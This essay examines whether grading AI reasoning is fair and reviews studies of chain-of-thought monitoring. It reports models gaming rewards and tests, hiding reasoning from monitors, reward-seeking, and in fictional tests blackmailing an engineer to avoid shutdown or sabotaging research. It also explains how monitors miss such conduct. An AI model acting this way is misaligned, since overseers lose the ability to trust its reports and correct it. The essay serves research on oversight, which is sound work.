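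Kundu and colleagues computed similarity scores from the models' actual answers to four sets of questions and had the models play each other. Mutual defection gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation gives each 2. When the score measured how often two models agreed on moral dilemmas, their average payoff was 1.73. When it measured how often they agreed on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, their answers differed so often that they nearly always defected, and their average payoff was 1.02. The researchers then let each model read its partner's exam answers and reasoning and judge the similarity. The models rated each other as much more similar than their answers were, and their average payoff rose to 1.62.

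## Is an AI whose reasoning is graded facing a fair problem?

The language models that read each other's exam answers and reasoning used what they read only to choose their own moves. A developer has more power over a model she trains, because she can make its reward depend on its reasoning. Whether the model then faces a fair problem depends on what she rewards and on what counts as one of the model's acts.

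### Four kinds of oversight

The simplest kind of training scores only outcomes. A coding agent gets 1 if its program passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't, and nobody looks at how it wrote the program.

A developer can keep that reward and also have a monitor read the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes roughly this arrangement for the company's reasoning models. Training teaches the model that its chain of thought is a private space where nobody punishes it for "thought crimes", but a monitor can still read it.

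Or she can reward the written reasoning itself. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, mention rewards for reasoning that is shorter, takes valid steps, follows a certain style or contains nothing offensive. A length penalty counts as grading the reasoning even though it ignores the content.

Finally, the developer can reward or penalise internal states. Anthropic has used a monitor that reads the network's internal activity, and it detected that the model was aware of its grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026). This monitoring would become a reasoning reward if the developer subtracted points whenever it detected that awareness.

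| What the reward depends on | Action-determined | Algorithm-invariant | Fair for Yudkowsky and Soares | Theory-extensional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Outcomes, while a monitor reads the reasoning | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Written reasoning | only if writing it is an act | only if writing it is an act | only if writing it is an act | usually |
| Internal states | no | no | no | usually |

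The first two rows are the same because reading the reasoning doesn't change the reward. Like the parking machine, the reward responds only to what the model has done.

The third row is harder to classify. The training algorithm treats every word the model writes as an action, and two models that write the same reasoning and answer get the same reward, so in that sense the problem is action-determined. But if the relevant act is submitting an honest program, two models can act alike and get different rewards because of what they wrote beforehand. We should choose between these descriptions based on the purpose of the test. Pupils need to see a tutoring program's working as well as its answers, so it makes sense to count the working as an act. If the test is meant to show which coding agent makes better choices about the code, the reasoning is part of the agent's procedure.

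Nobody would call a pattern of activity inside the network one of the model's acts. In the fourth row, two models could write identical text throughout and still earn different rewards. Most such rewards are at least theory-extensional, since they don't mention a decision theory, but they easily could. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, a second model labelled chains of thought by the kind of justification they contained. A developer who subtracted points for EDT-style reasoning would be treating her models as Schwarz's host treats his guests.

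Yudkowsky and Soares also require the agent to have accurate beliefs, but a model in training may not know how its developer computes the reward. If it loses points because it guessed wrongly about the grader, the lost points are weak evidence about how well it chooses. This qualification applies to all four rows.

Developers can also reward reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses a technical error that exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training.

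Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests detecting such errors by changing only the reasoning in random training episodes and checking whether the reward changes. This directly tests algorithm-invariance, because it varies how the model reached its answer while keeping the answer the same. Inspecting the reward function's inputs in 100 random episodes would also almost certainly have caught the larger error, with about a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing it, but would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the smaller one.

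### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. Two models do the same coding task many times. Both always finish it honestly, which earns 1. The first model sometimes notices a shortcut, such as editing the tests so that a broken program passes. In 20% of runs it writes about the shortcut and rejects it. The second model never writes about shortcuts. A monitor flags 90% of the runs in which the first model mentions one, and each flag costs 0.5. The first model's average reward is therefore

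1 − 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.91,

and the second model's is 1. Their programs are equally good, so the difference comes entirely from what the first model wrote on the way.

Now suppose the monitor accurately predicts what the model will do and flags a run only if it predicts the shortcut. It may read the same text. Both models always finish honestly, so it flags neither and both average 1. This monitor resembles the version of Newcomb's predictor that uses a brain scan.

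A third model makes the contrast sharper. It takes the shortcut in 20% of runs, never writes about it, and always passes the tests. The average rewards are then:

| | Outcome reward only | Penalty for mentioning a shortcut | Penalty for a predicted shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, writes about shortcuts | 1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Honest, doesn't write about them | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Takes shortcuts, doesn't write about them | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

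The outcome reward scores all three models the same because the tests can't detect the shortcut. The penalty for mentioning shortcuts makes the grading worse, because it ranks the silent cheat above the honest model that writes its thoughts down. Only the accurate predictor separates the cheat from the other two. But a monitor that reads only text would struggle to predict the third model's actions, because its text contains no sign of them.

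Real monitors fall somewhere between these two. Suppose 60% of the runs that mention a shortcut, across all the models a developer has tested, end with the model taking it. Flagging every mention is then a reasonable way to predict what models in general will do, but it is wrong every time about the honest model. The monitor has grouped that model with others that behave differently, much as the vaccine records mixed people with two genotypes. A monitor that also took into account the model's rejection of the shortcut would do better.

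Suppose the training algorithm favours attempts that score above their group's average. The first model's flagged runs score 0.5, which is 0.41 below its average, and its other runs score 0.09 above it, so training makes runs that mention a shortcut less likely. The developer presumably hopes the model will stop being tempted by shortcuts. But the model could score just as well by considering them without writing about them, or by describing them in words the monitor doesn't recognise.

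A monitor can affect the reward even without a penalty if it interferes with training runs. Korbak and colleagues point out that a developer can block a flagged response or replace it with a safer one. If she stops every flagged run and gives it 0 because the task is unfinished, the first model's average falls to 0.82, lower than under the explicit penalty. To keep the reasoning out of the reward, she also has to leave the stopped runs out of training.

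### Learning when the overseer knows the model's habits

An overseer may also respond to a model's policy. For example, she might check a model's work less often once it has a good record. Bell and colleagues showed that in Newcomb's problem, learning programs that estimate the value of each act can settle only on always two-boxing. That result is a consequence of a general theorem, which makes two assumptions:

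1. In the long run, the program almost always takes the acts it values most highly.
2. If its policy settles down, its estimates become accurate for that policy.

According to the theorem, if the policy settles down, it must be ratifiable, meaning that every act the agent ever takes under it has the highest expected reward, given that the agent has that policy. Otherwise, the program would accurately estimate that another act was better, and the program would change its policy.

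A ratifiable policy can be the worst one available, as always two-boxing is here, or the best. In Death in Damascus, if Death knows the agent's policy but can't foresee a random draw, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2, and no other policy does better.

Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards and the environment's other responses vary continuously with the policy. But a learning program may never reach one. One common kind takes the act it rates highest nearly every time and tries others at random with a small, shrinking probability. In Death in Damascus, this kind never chooses the two cities equally often, so it never settles on a policy. Another kind gives every act some probability and gradually favours the higher-rated acts more strongly. In a version where meeting Death in Aleppo still has some value, this kind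 reliably learned the best policy, going to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, provided the shift was slow enough.

The theorem has an awkward consequence for oversight, as another invented example shows. Suppose an overseer knows how often a model takes shortcuts and audits the same proportion of its runs. An honest run earns 1, a shortcut she misses earns 1.2 and a shortcut she catches earns 0. If the model never takes shortcuts, she never audits, so a shortcut would earn 1.2 and complete honesty isn't ratifiable. The only ratifiable policy is to take a shortcut in one run out of six, because a shortcut then earns 1.2 × 5/6 = 1 on average, the same as an honest run.

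If the model knows the rules, this problem is fair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, because the payoffs depend only on how the model behaves in it. But a learning program of the kind Bell and colleagues studied can't settle on honesty. The overseer could fix this by auditing 20% of runs regardless of the model's record. A shortcut would then earn 0.96 on average, and complete honesty would be ratifiable.

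Bell and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover algorithms that adjust a policy directly, as language-model training usually does, but those algorithms probably have a similar tendency. If an algorithm compares several attempts by one model at Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, all the attempts come from the same policy, so box B is equally likely to be full in each. The two-boxing attempts earn 5 more on average, so the algorithm makes two-boxing more likely.

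Aryal and colleagues avoid the difficulty by building an agent that compares whole policies. It uses infra-Bayesianism, an approach in which an agent can consider several hypotheses without saying how probable each one is, and picks the policy with the best worst-case expected reward. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. If the agent one-boxes with probability p and the predictor's accuracy is a, the average payoff is

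10 × [p(2a − 1) + 1 − a] + (1 − p).

This increases with p when 10(2a − 1) exceeds 1, that is, when accuracy is above 55%. In simulations, the agent consistently one-boxed above that level and two-boxed below it. But the researchers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. It succeeded because it compared policies, and the rule about worst cases seems to have played no part.

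A different experiment did involve learning. The agent repeatedly chose between two options, one of which gave a reward of 1 more often than the other. In some worlds, that option could also lose the agent 1,000. When 99% of worlds were dangerous, an ordinary Bayesian agent that started out believing only 1% were had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution reduced its reward. Its median shortfall from the best possible policy was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate expectations. Neither experiment shows how a language model would learn under an overseer who adapts to it.

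### Why acts may not be enough

The two honest models in the illustration deserve equal rewards if they would also behave alike everywhere else, but a developer has good reason to doubt that they would. Højmark and colleagues mention a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. A program for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. Both programs got the right results in training by methods that would fail elsewhere.

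Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, focus mainly on reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one test, a model had to produce a random odd number but was also shown stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. It answered 4. When the grader rewards good behaviour, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one can act identically.

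The researchers measured this tendency by training two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set of documents, graders reward a compact coding style, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers a longer one. The other set swaps these preferences. If the two copies write different code, each following its grader, the model is a reward-seeker. The researchers applied this test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, and the difference between the copies grew as training went on. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then needed that tool to finish its task. The later version's honesty depended far more than the earlier version's on what it believed graders rewarded.

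In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give a related reason to look beyond acts. They first trained models on documents about a specification, a statement of how a model should behave. Two models whose documents discussed different specifications could then adopt different values from identical training in good behaviour.

These results show that procedures that act the same in one test can act differently in other situations, but not that a developer should reward reasoning. Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking through behaviour because a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down. A developer could likewise test behaviour in more situations, which would still be fair under Arbital's wider definition. Reading the reasoning is most useful for situations the developer can't stage, such as one where the model is sure nobody is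 checking.

### Teaching the reasons for an act

Developers can also train a model on good reasoning without grading the model's own reasoning. Anthropic tried this after finding that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime when it had the opportunity.

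The researchers began with about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which an assistant did nothing wrong. Training on them reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. For a second set, they gave the assistant instructions, such as to think carefully about its role and act openly, then deleted these instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets but discussed its ethical reasons more often in the second. Training on the best version of the second set reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens (words or parts of words) reduced it to about 1%.

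A much smaller set of 3 million tokens did as well, even though it was less like the tests. It consists of conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The most important step in making them was to have Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

The model that learned from giving advice also did better on a broader audit. Training on dilemmas that closely resembled the tests improved test results without a matching improvement on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training.

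In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well, which reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

This is good evidence that the reasons in training examples affect how a model behaves in new situations, but much weaker evidence for rewarding a model's chain of thought. The "reasoning" in the transcripts was the explanation the assistant gave to the user, and the researchers had turned off the model's extended thinking. Most of the experiments also trained the model by imitation rather than by reward. Rewriting an answer to include better reasons may have improved it in other ways too, so the reasons may not account for the whole effect.

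### Does changing the text change the thinking?

The main argument against reasoning rewards is that they apply to the text, and the model may be able to change its text without changing its thinking. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model writes its thoughts down. The first is that it sometimes has to, because it performs a fixed number of processing steps for each token and must use the written text as working memory for any longer chain of steps. The second is that it tends to write its thoughts down even when it could manage without.

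Rejecting a shortcut probably takes very few reasoning steps. The honest model in the illustration may write about it only out of habit, and a penalty can remove the habit without removing the thought. Even when a task requires a lot of written reasoning, the incriminating part may be short enough to leave out. The problem grows as models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes this trend as already casting doubt on the future of this kind of monitoring.

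OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* refers to the company's "ongoing commitment" not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. It also reports tests in which 13 models had to control how they reasoned, for example by using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. No frontier model succeeded more than 15.4% of the time. OpenAI finds this reassuring, because models that can't follow such instructions may also be unable to disguise their reasoning from a monitor.

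But rewarding a model's reasoning can change what it writes even without deliberate control by the model. OpenAI therefore lists direct pressure on the chain of thought as a separate way monitorability could decline.

OpenAI's commitment concerns direct pressure, and Korbak and colleagues describe several indirect kinds. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding answers that look good may also make the reasoning look good. Raters who see the reasoning may let it influence how they score the answers. Developers may use a monitor to find and repair tasks that reward cheating, which over many training runs could favour models whose cheating the monitor doesn't detect.

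A contributor to Redwood Research's analysis guesses that indirect pressure matters more than the accidents at Anthropic. He thinks Anthropic's models write down much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because Anthropic's models don't distinguish sharply between reasoning and answers, so training on the answers affects both.

Even if indirect pressure already affects a model's reasoning, a developer can avoid adding to it by not rewarding the reasoning directly. But this indirect pressure means that an outcome reward can be algorithm-invariant and still change how the model reasons in ways that make monitoring harder.

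Korbak and colleagues think rewarding reasoning might make models reason more safely and could help with tasks whose outcomes are hard to check. They say a developer might reasonably use such a reward if it greatly improved a model's behaviour and made it only slightly harder to monitor. A developer could also reward openness. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training for monitorability improved it in several settings, though it is unclear how well the gains would survive further training. Rewarding openness might favour the honest model that writes about shortcuts over the one that doesn't, and would still give different rewards for the same acts.

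A blanket rule against reasoning rewards may therefore be too strict. But a developer who penalises a kind of reasoning should stop treating its absence as reassuring. A chain of thought that doesn't mention shortcuts is normally some evidence that the model isn't considering them, but after a penalty it may only show that the model has learned not to mention them.

### An overseer is not a predictor

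A developer chooses a test in order to shape the agent, whereas Newcomb's predictor has no interest in changing anyone and the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker only wants his money. An unfair test can therefore be useful to her. A teacher who gives marks for working may rank pupils badly by their ability to get the right answer but still make them better mathematicians. Conversely, the outcome reward in the illustration is fair but does nothing to discourage the silent cheat. When designing a reward, the developer should ask what kind of model it will produce. Fairness matters when she uses the scores to judge which model makes better decisions.

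Another difference is that the predictor makes her forecast before the choice, whereas a grader scores reasoning after the model has written it. The text causes the score, so followers of CDT, EDT and FDT who wanted a high score would all change what they wrote. This removes the disagreement that makes Newcomb's problem difficult.

The disagreement can return if the overseer has to estimate how much good an act did. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) considers an agent that wants only a high score from an overseer who cares about the money. The agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time. If the overseer sees the money before scoring, her score reflects how much there is, and the agent's own decision theory then determines how many boxes it takes.

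If the overseer sees only the agent's choice, she has to infer the money from it. If she uses EDT's method, she scores one-boxing at 900,000 and two-boxing at 101,000. Even an agent that follows CDT then takes one box, because doing so causes the higher score. If she uses CDT's method, two-boxing always scores 1,000 more, so even an agent that follows EDT takes both boxes. The agent's choice therefore depends on the overseer's decision theory, not its own. Oesterheld concludes that a developer who wants to make such judgements herself should score the act before seeing its results, although the scores will be less accurate and the agent may learn more slowly.

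The most important difference is that an agent has to be the kind that takes one box to get the million from an accurate predictor, while a model can avoid a penalty for mentioning shortcuts just by not mentioning them, even if it still takes them.

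## What happens to a model's reasoning when it is graded?

Models in training learn to leave things out of their reasoning. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising bad reasoning can make it less revealing without ending the misbehaviour (recounted in Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*). In 2026, researchers studied less direct pressures, such as a reward for short reasoning or a flawed reward for answers, and some tried to undo the damage. To compare these studies, we need a way to measure how revealing a model's reasoning is.

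### Measuring monitorability

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, give a monitor a model's reasoning and ask it to predict a particular fact about the model's behaviour. The result depends on both of them. If a model reasons openly in French and the monitor can't read French, that monitor learns nothing. The OpenAI researchers use three kinds of test:

- In an intervention evaluation, they change the model's input, for example by adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model then picks D more often, the monitor should be able to tell from the reasoning that the hint had an influence.
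- A process evaluation uses problems with only a few known routes to the answer, such as working out a muon's speed from how far it travels before it decays. Experts list the theorems that each route needs. When the model answers correctly, the monitor looks for one of those routes in its reasoning.
- An outcome-property evaluation concerns something that the output itself reveals. If a coding task is impossible and the model's program passes every test, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should be able to predict this from the reasoning.

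The usual score, g-mean², is the share of cheating runs that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of honest runs that it does not flag. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and raises false alarms on 10% of honest runs scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags half of all runs at random scores 0.25. Plain accuracy would be misleading because models misbehave at different rates. If a model cheats in 2% of runs, a monitor that never flags anything is right 98% of the time, but its g-mean² is zero.

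Interventions are harder to score because nobody can tell in which runs the hint determined the answer. Suppose a question has four options and the model guesses when it has no hint, so it picks each option 25% of the time. With a hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks the hinted option in 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 85% of runs. The researchers see only the 25% and the 85%, from which they can infer that the hint was responsible for at least (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85, or about 71%, of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags that share of the hinted answers gets full marks for catching true cases.

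Most of the models that Guan and colleagues tested, including GPT-5 Thinking and o3, were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Monitors that saw only the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, so a developer can often get similar ability and better monitorability from a smaller model that reasons for longer, though this takes more compute. Asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the model's reasoning about them also helped.

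The clearest failures came from tasks that the model couldn't complete because it lacked information or tools. It only had to pretend it had finished, a lie simple enough that it probably needs no written reasoning.

These tests have several weaknesses. In the example with four options, the hint decides 0.8 / 0.85, or about 94%, of the hinted answers, so a monitor could miss a quarter of those runs and still get full marks. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) traces the problem to the score's use of observed outcomes, because whether the hint caused an answer depends on what the model would have done without it. Process evaluations can't measure false alarms, and they count a valid route as a failure if the experts overlooked it. A capable model may find an honest solution to a task that the designers thought impossible, and the test would count it as cheating.

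Chance can also make monitorability appear to decline. Guan and colleagues originally ran each question 30 times with an intervention and 30 times without, and kept every question on which the intervention seemed to have some effect. Under that rule, noise alone makes roughly half of the interventions that do nothing look effective. In a test of whether the model deliberately underperforms, their results showed an apparent drop in monitorability late in one training run. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) corrected the method in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* by using 60% of the runs to choose questions and the rest to score them. Too few questions late in training then showed a real effect for them to report a score, so the apparent drop was not evidence that the model had started hiding anything.

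All the monitors in the original study were OpenAI models, which may have made the reasoning of other OpenAI models look easier to read. Only the outcome-property tests directly measure whether a monitor can catch misbehaviour. A model that readily mentions a professor's hint might still not mention sabotage.

### Control on instruction

OpenAI built more than 13,000 tasks, each based on a question from an existing benchmark, to test whether models can control their reasoning when instructed to. Frontier models complied in between 0.1% and 15.4% of attempts. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but continued to do so.

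Larger models scored somewhat higher, while models that reasoned for longer or had more reinforcement learning scored lower. The score of one version of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, fell more than tenfold during training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly.

A low score doesn't prove that a model's reasoning is revealing. The test uses following an instruction about lowercase letters as a stand-in for hiding a plan, and a model may be better at one than the other. OpenAI doesn't know why the scores are low or whether they will stay low.

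*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compares 12 models' scores for control with their monitorability on six of the evaluations that Guan and colleagues devised. The relationship between the two depended on the instruction and evaluation used, so one score can't replace the other. Models' control may be improving. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon can suppress information in its reasoning when told to.

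### Penalties and flawed rewards

Guan and colleagues trained two models the size of o4-mini to reveal less in their reasoning. They rewarded the first for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its monitorability fell sharply, mostly because it wrote much less. They penalised the second for mentioning any of three topics, including reward hacking (earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task). Its monitorability fell on only one of the 13 evaluations. They suspect the effect was small because these topics seldom came up in the training tasks. They ran few variations, so this is weak evidence that narrow penalties do only limited harm.

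Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, made hacking much easier to learn. They trained small Qwen models on three tasks with loopholes:

- In coding, the reward checked only the two tests that the model could see.
- In mathematics, it accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer.
- In translating theorems into the formal language Lean, it checked the grammar of the translation but not its meaning.

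When the researchers added a reward for reasoning that a monitor classified as innocent, the monitor became less accurate on all three tasks. On the coding task, the model hacked less for about the first 400 training steps. It then resumed hacking, and the monitor no longer detected it.

On the mathematics and Lean tasks, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply even when the reward was algorithm-invariant and ignored the reasoning. The reasoning stopped matching the behaviour, as the models wrote what looked like a genuine attempt and then gave an answer that used the loophole.

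Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, studied this effect on its own. They trained two copies of each model on identical prompts. One copy earned a reward that matched the stated task and the other a reward that contradicted it:

- The prompt set a word limit, and the flawed reward paid the model for exceeding it.
- The prompt asked the model to score two responses that people liked equally, and the flawed reward favoured the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude.
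- The prompt asked for a correct program, and the flawed reward paid only for programs that passed some tests and failed others.

The researchers used the open models gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. Copies trained on the flawed reward hacked it in 87% of runs on average, compared with 5% for the other copies. A monitor reading their reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks. On the first task, for example, a model might reason about staying within the limit and then write three times as much as the limit allowed.

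The average g-mean² for predicting a hack was 0.13. A coin toss would score higher, but only by wrongly flagging half of the runs without a hack. A stronger monitor helped when the reasoning contained clues, such as a draft of the faulty program, but not when the model was favouring Gemini.

The contradiction wasn't essential. When the researchers removed the word limit from the prompt, the average score on that task changed only from 0.21 to 0.19. But the word "degrades" in their title is a little strong, because monitorability stayed low as the models learned to hack rather than falling from a high level. The flawed rewards were also extreme, since few real graders consistently reward the opposite of what the prompt requests.

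Guan and colleagues found a more encouraging result in ordinary training at OpenAI. They tracked average monitorability through reinforcement learning for early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. It rose at first and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable dip partway through the second run. Monitorability mostly followed the length of the reasoning. Other runs may differ, but these two show that optimising a model's answers doesn't always ruin its reasoning.

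### Pressure for shorter reasoning

Every token costs money, so developers have a reason to reward short reasoning. If longer reasoning is easier to monitor, rewarding short reasoning might make models harder to oversee.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three open models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think) on 2,223 competition mathematics problems, using three kinds of length pressure. The first cuts off any response that exceeds a fixed limit. The second gives the model a target length in the prompt and penalises it for missing the target. The third compares each response with other attempts at the same problem and favours the shorter ones. The researchers tested the second kind at three target lengths, which gave 15 combinations of model and setting.

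They measured monitorability, using Guan and colleagues' intervention method, and faithfulness, which is how well the reasoning reflects the way the model actually decides. Reasoning can be monitorable without being completely faithful. For example, a model multiplying large numbers may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that knows some arithmetic can still follow its reasoning.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers asked other models to predict the trained model's answer to a similar question, with and without its reasoning on the original one. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the reasoning provides:

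(accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If reading the reasoning raises accuracy from 60% to 76%, for example, the score is 0.16 / 0.40 = 40%.

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations, mainly because the models became less consistent. Before training, Olmo based its answers to questions about diabetes almost entirely on the patient's glucose level, and its explanations named glucose as the main factor. After training with a medium target length, its explanations still did, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably, and its faithfulness score on those questions fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. Even an honest explanation can't help a reader predict a model's answers if the model answers differently each time. But one method cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and still raised its average faithfulness score from 29.8% to 33.1%.

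Monitorability fell less. One test gave the model clues about what a user wanted to hear and measured whether the monitor could tell that the clues had changed the model's advice. No model's score fell by more than 0.08, even though some wrote 70% less. A second test added a misleading remark to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular wrong answer. Most scores fell by 0.1 or less, but at the shortest target length all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

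The damage depended on how much the reasoning had shrunk, not just on its final length. At the shortest target, Olmo still wrote more than Qwen3-8B did under the fixed limit, but it scored 0.49 to Qwen's 0.83. These were small models answering single questions, so the results may not apply to agents that work on a task for hours.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

If training can make reasoning less informative, a different reward might make it more informative. Anwar and colleagues use mutual information, which measures how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output, beyond what the prompt already reveals. If it is zero, the reasoning can't help anyone predict any property of the output, but even when it is positive, the reasoning may not help predict the property that matters. For example, the reasoning might reveal which functions a program will use but not whether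 the program cheats.

They also prove a limit on how much a monitor can gain from reading the reasoning. Let I be the information, in natural-log units (nats), that the reasoning carries about a chosen property, such as whether the model cheats. Even an ideal monitor can improve its accuracy by at most √(2I) over reading the prompt alone. If I is 0.02, the gain is at most 20 percentage points.

To turn this into a reward, the training algorithm takes several attempts at the same prompt and asks how likely each output is after each piece of reasoning. The reward for an attempt is based on

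log (probability of the output after its own reasoning / its average probability after all the reasoning in the group).

If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average, the score is log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, or about 1.39, before adjusting for length. Reasoning that would fit any output equally well scores zero.

In the three tasks with loopholes, adding this reward kept the monitor fairly accurate, even while another reward encouraged the model to look innocent. The model stopped hacking on the coding task, never hacked on the mathematics task and hacked less on the Lean task. This reward also grades the model's reasoning, but it favours informative reasoning instead of penalising a topic.

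A model could try to earn the reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues tested this by telling gpt-oss-120b about the reward. The share of attempts that contained at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 26% or 55%, depending on the prompt. A second model classified only about 1% of attempts as deliberately gaming the reward, and the copying earned little extra reward. This is reassuring about gpt-oss-120b, but a more capable model might find a more effective way to game the reward.

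*Monitorability Is Trainable*, by some of the same researchers, uses mutual information in a separate training stage, without task reward or feedback from a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. The method concentrates on the least informative reasoning. It also penalises the model when a given piece of reasoning starts to lead to different outputs, so that the words keep their meaning.

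The researchers tried the new training on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing. The first was a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to write less. Another model rated the completeness and readability of its reasoning from 0 to 4, and the average rating on hard science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

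The other two had learned to hide misbehaviour. The first was a small coding model trained against a monitor. The second was a customer-support model that denied product defects. It had learned this concealment from invented documents, some of which described a monitor and a threat of shutdown.

| | Coding model, before | Coding model, after | Support model, before | Support model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
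| Runs with misbehaviour | 86.3% | 26.6% | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Share of these that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| Runs with misbehaviour that it missed | about 85% | about 17% | about 34% | about 2% |

The last row follows from the first two. For the coding model, most of the improvement came from hacking less. If the monitor had still caught only 1.4% of hacks, missed hacks would have fallen from 85% of runs to 26%. The paper calls this replacement, because the model swaps one way of reasoning and acting for another. In what it calls revelation, the model acts the same way but admits it. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the result. When the researchers rewarded the coding model just for writing more, the monitor caught 3.9% of its hacks.

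Yan and Hewitt's remedy makes reward hacking easier to detect but does little to reduce it, so it mainly helps developers who monitor what their models write. After a training run, another language model compares outputs that earned high and low rewards and guesses what the reward favours. The researchers then repeat the training with this guess in some of the prompts, so that the model learns to write about what is being rewarded. The share of hacks that the monitor caught rose from 18% to 85%, while the hacking rate fell only from 87% to 79%. Average scores rose by 0.24 for predicting a hack and by 0.42 for telling which reward had trained the model. The method also caused some false alarms about correctly trained models, especially on the task of scoring two responses.

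### Why the results differ

| Study | What training rewarded | Models | Effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and Hewitt | Answers that contradict the task | gpt-oss-20b and 120b, Nemotron 3 Nano | Monitor caught 18% of hacks |
| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | Correct answers with short reasoning | Qwen3-4B and 8B, Olmo3-7B | Mostly intact, worse under heavy compression |
| Anwar and colleagues | Flawed task reward, with or without rewards for looking innocent and for being informative | Mainly Qwen2.5-7B | Worse when looking innocent paid, much better when being informative also paid |
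| *Monitorability Is Trainable* | Informative reasoning only | gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-7B and others | Partial or nearly full recovery |

The biggest difference is that the influence on the model comes from the prompt in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' tests, and from thousands of small changes to the model's parameters in Yan and Hewitt's experiment. Models tend to discuss their prompts, and can state in one sentence that a user's opinion mattered. But nothing in Yan and Hewitt's prompt mentions the learned habit, and a model may never have had occasion to put it into words. This also limits what we can conclude from Guan and colleagues' intervention tests, which a model could pass while saying nothing about habits it picked up in training.

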